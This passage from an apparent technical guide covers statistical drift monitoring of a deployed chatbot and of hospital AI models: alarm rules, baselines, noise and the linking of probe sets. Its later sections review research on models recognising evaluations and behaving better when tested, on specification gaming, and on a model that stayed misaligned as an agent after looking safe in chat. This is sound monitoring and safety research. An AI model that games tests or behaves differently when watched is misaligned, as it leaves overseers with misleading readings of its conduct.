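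The company can divide its false-alarm allowance unequally among signals. Suppose it accepts one false alarm a year and reserves half the allowance for refusals of harmful requests. That signal gets a false-alarm interval of two years, and each of the other 49 gets one of 98 years. The ramp formula implies that detecting a drift of the same size in standard errors then takes only about 17% longer on the other signals.

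If a drift affects several signals at once, the company can also combine them. When the noise in the signals is independent, r² in the ramp formula becomes the sum of the signals' own r² values. With ten signals that each drift by 0.025 standard errors a day, detection would take about 19 days, compared with 40 for one signal alone. If only one of the ten drifts, detection from the combined signal takes about 87 days.

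*Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (2015) covers the case where the signals that will change are not known in advance. Its rule combines evidence across all the signals but requires a guess at the share that will be affected. When false alarms are rare enough, the detection delay depends mainly on the total information in the affected signals, and a wrong guess has little effect. At moderate false-alarm rates, the guess can still matter. A simpler approach is to run one CUSUM on the combined signals and a separate one on each signal, and to divide the false-alarm allowance among them.

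## How the choice of baseline can hide a slow change

Published run lengths for control charts usually assume that the baseline is known exactly and that each day's noise is independent of the last. A company that monitors a chatbot for a year can't rely on either assumption. It also has to choose which earlier readings to compare new ones with, and some choices hide a slow decline completely.

### Rolling and fixed baselines

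With a *rolling baseline*, the company compares new readings with recent ones, such as each week's with those from the week before. A *fixed baseline* is always the readings from one early period.

Suppose the company now asks 500 questions a day and compares each seven-day average with the previous one. The detection limit for this comparison is about 2 points. If the chatbot's share of acceptable answers falls by 0.05 points a day, each average is 0.35 points below the last. After a year the chatbot has lost about 18 points, but the weekly difference is still only 0.35 points. At the 5% level, the weekly comparison would show a significant fall about 7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for an unchanged chatbot. The company would see three or four such falls a year instead of one, which is too small a difference to be a reliable sign of drift. If it compared each week with a fixed baseline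 instead, the loss would reach the 2-point detection limit in about six weeks.

A rolling comparison can reliably detect a steady drift only if the loss between the two periods exceeds the detection limit. With periods seven days apart and a limit of 2 points, the drift has to be at least 0.29 points a day. Comparing this week with a week 60 days earlier lowers that minimum to about 0.03 points a day. The weekly differences still contain evidence of the drift, because when the company adds them all up, every week cancels except the first and the last, which gives the fixed comparison.

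Chauvin and colleagues' hourly tracker also has a rolling baseline, since it compares each day's token probabilities with the previous day's. If the log probability of a typical token fell by 0.1 a day, the daily statistic would stay near 0.1, far below the alarm level of 1.0. Within a month, the token's probability would be a twentieth of its original value. The 37 changes they flagged therefore don't show how many services drifted slowly.

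AdWin (adaptive windowing) uses the data to set how far back it looks. *One or two things we know about concept drift* describes how it keeps past values in one window, tries every point at which to divide them, and looks for the largest difference between the averages before and after, relative to the noise. If the window can keep growing, AdWin eventually detects a slow drift. In a 45-day record from the 500-question chatbot, the averages of the two halves would differ by about 1.1 points, which is roughly the detection limit for that comparison. AdWin would need somewhat longer than 45 days, because trying many dividing points requires a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms.

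An experiment on electricity demand shows the same dependence on speed. *Two-phase drift monitoring and automatic retraining (TPDM-AR) for electric load forecasting* added artificial drifts to a month of data, each growing steadily to a final size between 10 and 50%. AdWin first raised an alarm on March 23 for the smallest drift, when it had reached about 7.5%, and on March 11 for the largest. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM, raised its alarm on March 25 for the smallest drift and March 11 for the largest. A third detector, KSWIN, raised its alarm on March 15 whatever the size of the drift, which suggests it was responding to something else in the data.

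### The costs of a fixed baseline

A fixed baseline contains a sampling error that later readings never average out. If the first month's score happened to be half a point above the system's true level, every later comparison will include half a point of decline that didn't happen. This matters most for a rule that accumulates evidence, such as a CUSUM, because it adds the same error every day.

According to published run lengths, the usual CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 465 days when its baseline is correct. A baseline averaged over 16 days has a standard error of a quarter of the daily noise, or half a point for the 200-question chatbot. If the baseline is off by that much, the CUSUM responds as it would to a real shift and gives a false alarm after about 139 days on average. With a four-day baseline, an error of one standard error shortens this to 38 days. About one baseline in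 three is off by at least one standard error.

A longer baseline is more precise, but it may include some of the drift. *Validation is not enough*, a study of four clinical AI systems, compares the first six months after deployment with the rest of an 18- to 24-month record. If a system lost 0.05 points a day from its first day, its average over those six months would be about 4.5 points below its starting level, and later comparisons would understate the total loss by that amount.

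Legitimate changes also build up when the baseline is fixed. Suppose the company tightens its refund policy and the chatbot, correctly, starts to refuse more requests. Its refusal rate will then always differ from last year's baseline. The natural response is to reset the baseline after each approved release, but this can turn a fixed baseline into a rolling one. A drift of 0.02 points a day amounts to 1.8 points per quarter, so a company that resets every quarter would never see it reach a 2-point limit, even though the loss over a year would be about 7 points.

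It's better to keep the original baseline and measure the effect of each release. Before a release, the company can run the old and new versions side by side and record the difference. If the share has fallen by 4 points since January and the approved releases account for 2 of them, the other 2 points still need an explanation. The estimate for each release has its own error, which the company has to include in the uncertainty of the remainder. A rolling comparison is still useful because it helps show when an abrupt change happened.

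### Noise that lasts for several days

Both kinds of baseline rely on averaging, which works best when errors on different days are independent. But a server may be overloaded all week, or a news story may bring in unusual requests for several days. In either case, readings taken close together share part of their error.

Suppose neighbouring days have a correlation of ρ, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further day. An average over n days is then about as precise as an average over

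n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent days. Statisticians call this number the *effective sample size*. With ρ at 0.6, thirty days carry the information of only about 7.5 independent days. For the 200-question chatbot, the standard error of a thirty-day average would be about 0.8 points instead of 0.4. If the company assumed independence and tested such averages at the 5% level, it would get a false alarm about a third of the time.

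A correlation of 0.6 is more plausible for live traffic than for a small probe set. The random choice of words adds noise that is independent from day to day, which lowers the correlation between neighbouring readings. If this noise contributes 1.6 points a day and a persistent server effect contributes 1 point, the correlation is at most about 0.3. Asking more questions reduces only the random part, so the correlation rises and a long average improves less than it would if all the noise were independent.

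The company can estimate ρ from a period in which it believes nothing changed. Thirty daily readings are barely enough, because the estimate has a standard error of nearly 0.2. A slow drift during the period also inflates the estimate, so the company might mistake the change it wanted to find for noise and widen its alarm limits to allow for it.

### Finding where averaging stops helping

When the correlation between readings fades within a few days, averaging over a longer period still improves precision, but more slowly than it would with independent readings. If the level follows a *random walk*, in which each day's level is the previous day's plus a small random step, a longer average can eventually give a worse estimate of the present level. The steps accumulate, so older readings become less and less informative about the present level.

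Makers of atomic clocks have the same difficulty, because a clock's rate both jitters and wanders. In 1966 David Allan, a physicist at the US National Bureau of Standards, described a measure that shows how long to average, now known as the *Allan deviation*. A company can calculate it from its daily readings:

1. Divide the readings into consecutive blocks of m days and average each block.
2. Subtract each block's average from the next block's.
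3. Square these differences, take their mean, halve it and take the square root.
4. Repeat with other values of m and plot the results.

When the readings are independent, halving the mean makes the result equal to the ordinary standard error of a block's average. The table shows the expected values for the 200-question chatbot, with daily noise of 2.1 points. In the last column, the chatbot's underlying level also takes a random step each day, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

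| Block length | Independent readings | Readings that also wander |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.10 points | 2.10 points |
| 7 days | 0.79 points | 0.85 points |
| 18 days | 0.49 points | 0.70 points |
| 30 days | 0.38 points | 0.74 points |
| 90 days | 0.22 points | 1.12 points |

A daily step of 0.2 points is too small to see in the daily readings, but it makes 18 days the best block length for averaging and makes a 90-day average less useful than a 7-day one. In general, the best block length is about √3 × σ/s days, where σ is the daily noise and s is the size of a typical daily step.

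The difference between two neighbouring blocks has a standard deviation of √2 times the Allan deviation, and the detection limit is 2.8 times that standard deviation. The smallest sudden fall the company can detect by comparing neighbouring blocks is therefore about 2.8 points. If the readings had been independent, 90-day blocks would have lowered the limit to 0.9 points.

A steady decline also makes the Allan deviation curve rise, in proportion to the block length, whereas a random walk makes it rise only with the square root of the block length. A long record would distinguish the two, but a year of readings contains only four 90-day blocks, and the three differences between them are far too few. The curve also can't show whether the chatbot or the measuring equipment is drifting. Running the same probe set on an open model with frozen weights, on hardware that the company controls, would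 help to show which.

### Changes in the requests

When customers' requests change, the company can reweight its live readings to a standard mix of requests, such as the baseline mix. Without this correction, a change in the mix can even reverse the trend in the readings.

Suppose again that the chatbot answers 95% of simple requests acceptably and 75% of difficult ones. With 30% of requests difficult, the overall share is 89%. The company then opens a phone line for complicated cases, and difficult requests fall to 10% of the chatbot's traffic. Meanwhile, the chatbot gets worse at both kinds, answering 93% of simple requests and 73% of difficult ones acceptably. The overall share still rises to 91%. With the original mix, it would have been 87%, which correctly shows a 2-point decline. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

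The correction assumes that requests of each kind are as difficult as they used to be, and that the company still sorts them in the same way. A kind that did not exist in the baseline period has no standard weight, so the company has to report it separately. The company should also sort requests by something the chatbot doesn't influence. The customer's first message is safer to use than the whole conversation, because a chatbot that gives confusing answers will turn simple requests into long conversations that are classed as difficult, and the correction will then hide part of the decline.

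*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* applies this kind of adjustment to CUSUM charts of chest X-ray software. It adjusts only for age and sex, which, according to the paper, may not account for all differences between patients.

Reweighting can also make the estimate less precise. Suppose billing questions made up half of the standard mix but are now only 5% of traffic. A sample of 200 answers then contains about ten billing questions, which count for half the score. If the chatbot answers 90% of each kind of question acceptably, the standard error rises from 2.1 to 4.9 percentage points. The company can avoid most of this increase by deliberately sampling more billing questions.

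A standard mix can also hide a real problem. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical hospital that checks an algorithm each month on 90 men and 10 women, the same proportions as among its patients. If most of the patients are later women and the algorithm is less accurate for them, the monthly result stays the same while the hospital's actual error rate rises. The company should therefore plot both the standardised share, which shows whether the chatbot has changed, and the raw share, which shows what customers are getting.

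### Replacing the probe set

A fixed probe set avoids the problem of changing requests but eventually needs replacing. Products disappear, correct answers change, and questions may leak into training data. If the company starts again with new questions and a new baseline, it loses the record of any drift that had built up.

The company can instead run the old and new test sets together for a while, with the same scorer and in the same sessions, so that server effects cancel. Suppose the chatbot scores 88% on the old set and 84% on the new one over two weeks. The company can then add 4 points to later readings from the new set to continue the old trend line.

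The 4-point offset is an estimate. If each set has 1.6 points of random noise a day, the standard error of the offset after two weeks is 1.6 × √(2/14), or about 0.6 points. This *linking error* stays in every later comparison with the original baseline, however long the new set runs. International school tests such as PISA have the same problem when they change their questions, and publish linking errors for comparisons between years.

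Linking errors accumulate with each replacement. After four replacements, independent errors of 0.6 points each combine to 1.2 points, so the detection limit for the whole period can't be lower than about 3.4 points. Running each pair of sets together for eight weeks instead of two would halve both figures.

A constant offset also assumes that later changes will affect scores on both sets equally, but they may not. A set on which the chatbot already scores 99% leaves almost no room to show an improvement, and the score on a set with more refund questions will fall further if the chatbot gets worse at handling refunds. The company can check for this by keeping a few dozen of the old questions after the switch. It could also replace a quarter of the questions at a time, so that each version shares most of its questions with the one before, though linking errors would still build up as the original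 questions disappear.

### Evidence from hospital records

Hospitals have much longer records than language-model services do, and they often learn later whether a prediction was right. For one of the largest studies, *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), Davis, Dorn and colleagues trained three models on operations that US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals carried out in 2013. The models estimated each patient's risk of death, pneumonia or unplanned readmission within 30 days. The researchers then checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, on about 1.57 million operations.

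One copy of each model stayed unchanged for ten years as a fixed point of comparison. Its accuracy declined for all three outcomes, and so did its calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the outcomes occur. A second copy was recalibrated whenever a version of AdWin detected that its calibration was getting worse, which happened twice for the mortality model, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmission. Four of the twelve updates came in 2014, soon after training, and four in 2020, when the pandemic began.

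Recalibration kept the mortality and pneumonia models' risk estimates stable but did not restore their accuracy. Someone who monitored only the calibration of the updated copies would have seen little sign of the decline visible in the unchanged copies. The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for White patients, which the overall figures did not show. Updating the model improved its accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap.

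The patient mix also changed, with women's share of operations rising from 7.6% in 2013 to 11.5% in 2023. The mortality model was initially 12.5 points more accurate for women than for men, so this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy by about half a point and hidden a little of the decline. The pneumonia model's accuracy also varied with the seasons, even though the model took the month of surgery into account. Comparing consecutive quarters would make this cycle look like drift, so each quarter is better compared with the same quarter a year earlier.

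Kore and colleagues tested a rolling baseline on 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. Their monitor compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the two. It detected a change when COVID-19 arrived and another when the first wave ended, both with a delay. The second alarm is expected with a rolling baseline, because a return to normal is also a change from the period before it. Part of the delay probably arose because the researchers lengthened a period if too few patients came in to supply 500 images.

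Sample size greatly affected which changes the monitor could detect. When Kore and colleagues artificially increased the proportion of male patients by up to 50%, samples of 500 images never produced a significant result. With 4,000 images, the monitor detected an increase of 40%. At the average rate in their data, collecting 4,000 images would take about a month, and a smaller hospital would need much longer. Sensitivity also varied by patient group. With 4,000 images, the monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in those aged 65 and over.

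A long period can also dilute a short-lived change. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, monitored a model that predicts deaths among patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They found no significant shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but a 14-day rolling window showed shifts in April 2020, during the first wave. They chose 14 days partly because the average hospital stay was just under two weeks.

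These monitors looked for changes in the patients' data or the models' outputs, but these changes can be harmless. In Kore and colleagues' study, the model's overall ability to distinguish sick from healthy patients barely changed during the first wave. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested the distinction between change and harm directly by altering the internal numbers of two public chest X-ray models without changing the outputs under study. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six tests, and a monitor of the outputs raised none. Neither model met the accuracy standard the researchers had set in advance, so the experiment is better evidence about what monitors respond to than about clinical risk.

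The best window of recent data for updating a model may be a poor baseline for monitoring it. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* explains that a short window follows changes quickly but may contain too few patients, while a long one can lag behind. The team chose a sliding window of 2,000 patients for its models of COVID-19 survival. This suits retraining, which aims to adapt the model to recent patients, but a monitor that used the same window as its only baseline would also adapt to a slow decline and could fail to report it.

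## When the system responds to being measured

A monitor's readings show how a system behaves when the monitor is asking the questions. The company wants to know how its chatbot behaves with customers, which may be different. The *test-to-use gap* is the difference between the two, so at any moment

reading = behaviour in use + test-to-use gap

Suppose the chatbot answers 90% of the probe questions acceptably but only 87% of customers' questions of the same kind and difficulty. The gap is 3 points, and every reading is 3 points too high. This makes the level wrong but not the trend, because subtracting an earlier reading from a later one gives

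change in reading = change in behaviour in use + change in gap

A constant gap between the chatbot's readings and its performance with customers doesn't affect the trend, but a changing gap biases it, and asking more questions of the same kind doesn't remove the bias. If the chatbot loses 0.1 points a day with customers while the gap grows by 0.1 points a day, the readings stay level, and no alarm rule or baseline that uses them can detect the decline.

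### How much recognition it takes to hide a trend

The gap can grow because a model gets better at recognising tests, an ability known as *evaluation awareness*. An extreme case shows how much this could matter. Suppose the chatbot sometimes breaks a rule, for example by disclosing another customer's data, but never does so on a probe that it recognises as a test. On other probes it breaks the rule as often as it does with customers. Then

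reading = true violation rate × (1 − share of probes recognised)

The table uses assumed values for both rates.

| True violation rate | Share of probes recognised | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 1.96% |
| 4% | 2% | 3.92% |
| 4% | 20.6% | 3.18% |
| 4% | 51% | 1.96% |
| 2% | 20.6% | 1.59% |

If the violation rate rises from 2% to 4% while the share of probes the system recognises rises from 2% to 20.6%, the reading still rises, from 1.96% to 3.18%. The trend is in the right direction but understates the increase. Recognition would have to reach 51% to keep the reading flat, because the share of unrecognised probes must halve to hide a doubling of violations.

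The smaller increase is harder to detect. About 1,200 answers per period would be enough if recognition stayed at 2%, but the company needs about 2,700 with the rise to 20.6%, according to the sample-size formula for two independent samples.

Recognition can also create a false trend. If violations stay at 2%, the same rise in recognition lowers the reading to 1.59%, which looks like an improvement. If a later version of the model recognises fewer tests, the reading goes back up, and the company may get an alarm even though the chatbot treats customers as it did before.

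The formula assumes that recognition is equally common on all probes. In practice, a request for someone else's data probably looks more like a test than a question about delivery times. If only 4% of the probes would provoke a violation and the model recognises all of them, the reading is zero, even if it recognises no others. A low average recognition rate is therefore reassuring only if the rate is also low on the probes most likely to provoke a violation.

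### Choosing and training versions by their scores

The gap can change even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being measured. *Goodhart's law* holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. A company makes its monitoring signal a target when it uses the signal to choose between versions of its product.

Suppose the developers write 20 new versions of the system prompt, all equally good for customers, and release the one that scores best on the 200 probe questions. Each version's score on the probe questions differs by chance from how well it would score on customers' questions, with a standard deviation of, say, 1 point. The best of the 20 will typically score about 1.9 points above their average, so the reading rises by about that much even though the service to customers hasn't improved. If each release builds on the last and these chance differences are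 independent, three releases would add more than 5 points, enough to hide a real decline of that size.

Training on the metric can widen the gap further because it repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to raise the score. Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) with a model that had become misaligned after it learned to cheat on coding tasks. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made the model look well behaved in chat evaluations, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. A monitor that used only chat prompts would have recorded a recovery. More generally, a model trained against a monitor can learn to score well on it while keeping the behaviour the monitor was built to detect.

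A change of settings can have a similar effect. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) covers cases where a model exploits the way a task is specified instead of doing what was intended. Exploits were slightly more common at higher reasoning effort, though the size of the effect varied substantially between models. If the company raises the chatbot's reasoning effort and its score improves, some of the improvement could come from the chatbot exploiting weaknesses in the scorer.

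### How well models recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can distinguish evaluations from real use. They collected 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every record, for example whether it came from a benchmark or from a real user. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance.

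The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-model families. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. Anthropic's rose from 0.76 to 0.89, but its lowest score came from a smaller type of model. A company that keeps the same probes through several upgrades should therefore expect newer models to be better at recognising them.

These scores describe what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models notice without being asked, provided that the models answer honestly. The scores also depend on the records and questions used. Every model rated records of Claude's work as more like real use than records from GPT or Gemini models, and the model that produced a record explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Using one fixed set of questions for all models lowered the AUC by up to 0.08 for some of them.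 A company that wants to compare recognition between dates therefore also has to measure it the same way each time.

Researchers can also count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% across training. The level depends heavily on the test, since *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives a rate of 10 to 15% for the same model in behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models.

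*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* followed the change in an open model, using saved copies that its developers published from throughout its training. The researchers gave each copy the same 444 harmful requests eight times. Before any training as an assistant, the model mentioned a possible test in about 1% of its reasoning. The rate rose substantially when the developers trained the model on example answers and fell sharply when they trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. It rose again by about half during the final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass automatic checks.

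The example answers probably explain much of the first rise. On the safety questions shared by the first two stages, 21% of the example answers mentioned a possible test, compared with 8% of the preferred answers in the second stage. A provider could therefore change how often its model mentions tests by taking training examples from a different source. The researchers note that OLMo is unlikely to represent the most advanced models, but their results show that awareness doesn't always rise as training continues.

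Models can also recognize a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, the researchers could distinguish tests from real use by reading its internal activations, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet the models showed signs of awareness in only 0.2 to 6% of their outputs, and the internal signal barely predicted which ones.

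*Measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* used models that other researchers had trained to believe that they should add type hints, a kind of annotation, to Python code during evaluations. Extra type hints therefore show that a model has recognised a test even when it doesn't mention one. By default, nearly all of the extra hints came with an explicit mention of a test. When the researcher told the models to answer immediately, without reasoning, they also added extra hints without mentioning a test. Counting how often a model mentions being tested may therefore work reasonably well when the model reasons at length but fail when its reasoning is switched off.

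### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it normally does. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and changing behaviour in response. Only the last creates a gap between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use, and the evidence that it happens is mixed.

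Some studies find a clear association between models mentioning a possible test and refusing harmful requests. In work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which the OLMo study builds on, models mentioned a possible test in about 3 to 6% of runs, and in those runs they refused 3 to 18 percentage points more often. If the mentions caused the whole difference, they would raise the overall refusal rate by between 0.1 and 1.1 points. That is too small to hide a fall of several points, but mentions could become more frequent, and the estimate leaves out runs where a model recognized a test without saying so.

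Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found that the effect of noticing a test may depend on what the model thinks is being tested. They chose the 55 harmful requests that prompted the most mentions of testing and ran the open model Qwen3-32B 500 times on each. The model refused 34.7% of the time when it did not mention a test, 42.6% when it described a test of its abilities and 79.8% when it described a test of its safety.

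Part of this difference arises because the requests that most resemble safety tests are often ones the model would refuse anyway. Giving every request equal weight reduces the difference between the first and last figures from 45 points to 35, but doesn't fully correct for this. If the remaining 35 points were entirely causal, and the model came to see an extra 10% of runs as safety tests, its measured refusal rate would rise by 3.5 points without any change in its refusal rate in use. The total number of mentions of tests might not change, because a fall in mentions of ability tests could offset the rise in mentions of safety tests.

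Other evidence suggests that awareness of being tested has little effect. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compared hints about a preferred answer that came from the user with hints that came through a tool. For 11 of 15 models, mentions of testing stayed below 5% in every condition, and excluding the runs that contained them showed that they did not explain the difference between the two kinds of hint.

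These results can all be true because the studies used different models and measured different behaviours. An obvious test of whether a model will help build a bomb would probably change its behaviour more than a mathematics problem would. The company should therefore worry more about a changing gap in its safety signals than about one in its share of acceptable answers.

Researchers with access to a model's activations can check whether its awareness of being tested changes its behaviour by suppressing the internal signal of that awareness. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reproduces a passage from an Anthropic system card (a safety report published with a new model) that describes doing this in the company's automated behavioural audits. Inhibiting one signal that distinguished testing from conversation moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced mentions of testing. Random changes of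 the same kind had much smaller effects. With the signal inhibited, the model misbehaved more than Claude Opus 4.5 normally did but less than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

This is good evidence that recognition was improving that model's results, but it doesn't measure the gap precisely. Zhuang and Aranguri cite work in which unrelated changes to a model's activations reduced awareness as effectively as changes designed to do so, and other work in which the awareness signal overlapped with a signal for the user's intentions. Suppressing such a signal could make a model less cautious for reasons unrelated to testing. In their own experiment, steering Qwen away from awareness also changed the kind of awareness that remained. The share of mentions that named no purpose for the test rose from 19% to 42%.

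*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) concludes that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. One outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often appeared to recognise the tests. Recognition this frequent would break a drift monitor's series of readings, because the company could no longer interpret the latest ones.

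### When people act on a warning

People can also change the gap by acting on a model's warnings. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients a month as likely to develop pneumonia after surgery, and 40 of them would develop it without extra care. If nurses give extra care to all 100 and this halves the risk, only 20 develop pneumonia. The share of correct warnings appears to fall from 40% to 20%, although the model's predictions are as good as before. If wards adopt the practice one after another over a year, the fall looks like gradual drift.

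The same feedback can hide a real decline. Suppose the model gets worse, so that only 30 of every 100 flagged patients would develop pneumonia without extra care. If busy nurses stop responding to the warnings at about the same time, the number of cases rises from 20 to 30, and the model appears to have improved.

The hospital can record which patients received extra care, but comparing only the untreated patients isn't a fair test if nurses treat the sickest first. Withholding care at random would solve this problem but would usually be unethical. Rao and colleagues list feedback loops between people and AI among the unsolved challenges of monitoring.

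The chatbot's monitor creates a simpler feedback loop. If the company repairs the chatbot after every reading of 86% or lower, it will tend to overestimate how well the repairs work, because some of those readings are low by chance. An unchanged chatbot averages 90% on the next day, so even a useless repair would appear to gain at least 4 points on average. The company can avoid this by measuring again after the alarm but before the repair, and judging the repair against that second reading. It should also use questions other than the ones that failed, because if engineers fix only the failures they have seen, the readings on those questions will improve more than the service does.

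### Kaplan's models with reasoning on and off

A monitor may also test a configuration that customers don't use. Kaplan's experiment with Qwen shows how large the resulting gap can be. He trained copies of the model on different shares of harmful medical advice, keeping the questions and the amount of training the same, and tested each copy with its reasoning on and off.

The first three rows of the table show the percentage-point change in how often the model declined extra resources, compared with a copy trained only on correct answers. The last two show how often Qwen gave harmful answers to new medical questions. Llama has no reasoning phase, and Kaplan did not train it at the two lowest shares.

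| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical advice, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical advice, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

At 75% harmful data, the drift was about 1 point with reasoning on and 30 points with it off. With reasoning on, the 90% interval ruled out a drift of more than 3 points, apart from possible differences between servers. Both tests used the same weights, so the reasoning setting alone accounts for the difference.

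Suppose the company used this model, monitored it with reasoning on, and switched reasoning off for 20% of customers to save money. Average drift across all customers would be about 7 points, while the monitor would show about 1. If the company later switched reasoning off for half of its customers, average drift would reach about 16 points, and the monitor would still show about 1.

A small amount of reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate run at 75% harmful data, the drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points when Kaplan allowed up to 256 tokens of reasoning, even though he usually had to cut the model off before it finished. When he replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or one repeated sentence, the drift was about 15 points, compared with 23 with no reasoning and 5 with the model's own reasoning in the same run. This suggests that the content of the reasoning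 accounts for most of the reduction, but the effect of the filler is uncertain because it was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons.

None of this shows that the model was hiding its drift on purpose. Kaplan scored the end of the reasoning behind each answer to see whether the model reached a selfish conclusion and then gave an acceptable answer. This happened in fewer than 2% of replies, including those from the copy trained entirely on harmful advice. When that copy's reasoning and answer disagreed, the reasoning was usually better than the answer. The check was coarse because Kaplan had validated the scorer on answers rather than on reasoning, but it is evidence against deliberate concealment.

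He offers three other explanations, which could all be partly true. The harmful examples contained no reasoning, so the training may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may give the model's original safety training more chance to influence the answer. Reasoning also brings every copy close to a perfect score, which leaves less room for differences, though this can't explain a 30-point drift. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would test the first explanation.

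Even the rule for handling unfinished answers affected the result. In the main experiments, when the model used up its token allowance without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again, up to three times. When he instead cut off the reasoning at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, a drift of about 4 points appeared at 75% harmful data. A monitor that automatically retries failed requests could hide part of a drift in the same way.

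Kaplan also checked whether recognition of the test could explain his results. Two judge models rated how likely his questions were to come from a test, and the average was 6 out of 7. Across the 30 self-interest questions, this rating had essentially no correlation with the amount of drift. On 11 to 15% of questions, the unmodified model and the copies trained on medical advice mentioned being tested. When Kaplan put 100 harmful exchanges in the unmodified model's prompt, its rate rose to 75%, but its answers showed no drift.

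This makes it less likely that recognition shaped the drift Kaplan measured, but 30 questions provide limited evidence. With so few, a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation of about 0.3 in either direction. Nearly all the questions also looked like tests, and Kaplan had no real users' questions to compare them with. He acknowledges that the check does not apply to a model that hides drift deliberately.

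### Unused probes and metrics kept out of training

The simplest defence against the configuration problem is to test every setting that customers use, including those with shorter or no reasoning. The company can then weight the results by each setting's share of traffic. Other causes of a changing gap need different remedies.

Probes that the developers have never used can show whether the ordinary readings have improved only because people optimised for them. Suppose the company tests last year's version and the current one, and the score has risen by 5 points on the old questions but by only 1 point on 200 unused questions. The 4-point difference suggests that much of the improvement is specific to the old set. But the two sets contain different questions, and real changes vary from question to question. With the variance of 0.02 assumed for a drifting system in the earlier worked example,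 the detection limit for such a difference is about 4 points, even if the company asks each question an unlimited number of times. Halving that limit would take about 800 questions in each set.

A new probe can look as much like a test as an old one, so the model may still recognise it. More realistic wording may not prevent this. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that open models' awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions that told the model to reflect on its own thinking also eliminated this awareness, even in capable models. The company could therefore base its probes on tasks that customers bring, though an ordinary task rarely tests a dangerous behaviour.

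Fewer mentions of being tested can also give false reassurance. In a test of whether models would sabotage safety research, UK AISI found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned testing less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but both models could distinguish tests from real use when prompted.

The company can also hide some metrics from the people who train the model and choose its releases. This prevents direct optimisation, but a hidden metric may still become less useful. If managers block every release that does badly on it, developers will gradually learn which changes pass, even if they never see the questions. Training on a similar public metric could have the same effect. Secrecy also doesn't stop the model from recognising the questions as a test.

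### Real traffic and direct measurement of the gap

Scoring a random sample of real conversations avoids the test-to-use gap, because they are the use the company cares about. Some evidence suggests that models rarely mistake these conversations for tests. jeibros, in *Claude knows when you're testing it*, summarises Anthropic research that found internal signs of unstated awareness of being tested in under 1% of real conversations and 16 to 26% of safety tests. This is a second-hand account on a personal blog, so the figures need checking against the original.

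Live samples also tend to lack known correct answers, and their mix of requests changes. They cover only what customers currently ask, so even a large, clean sample provides little evidence about how the system would handle requests that nobody has made yet.

A company can instead test a new version before release by replaying real conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed removing the last reply from a real conversation and having another model write a new one. Li and colleagues found that this doesn't remove every clue that the conversation is a test. Even when they regenerated up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, the identity of the original model explained 8 to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations looked. The problem should be smaller when the conversations come from a recent version of the same model, but the company would need to check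 this.

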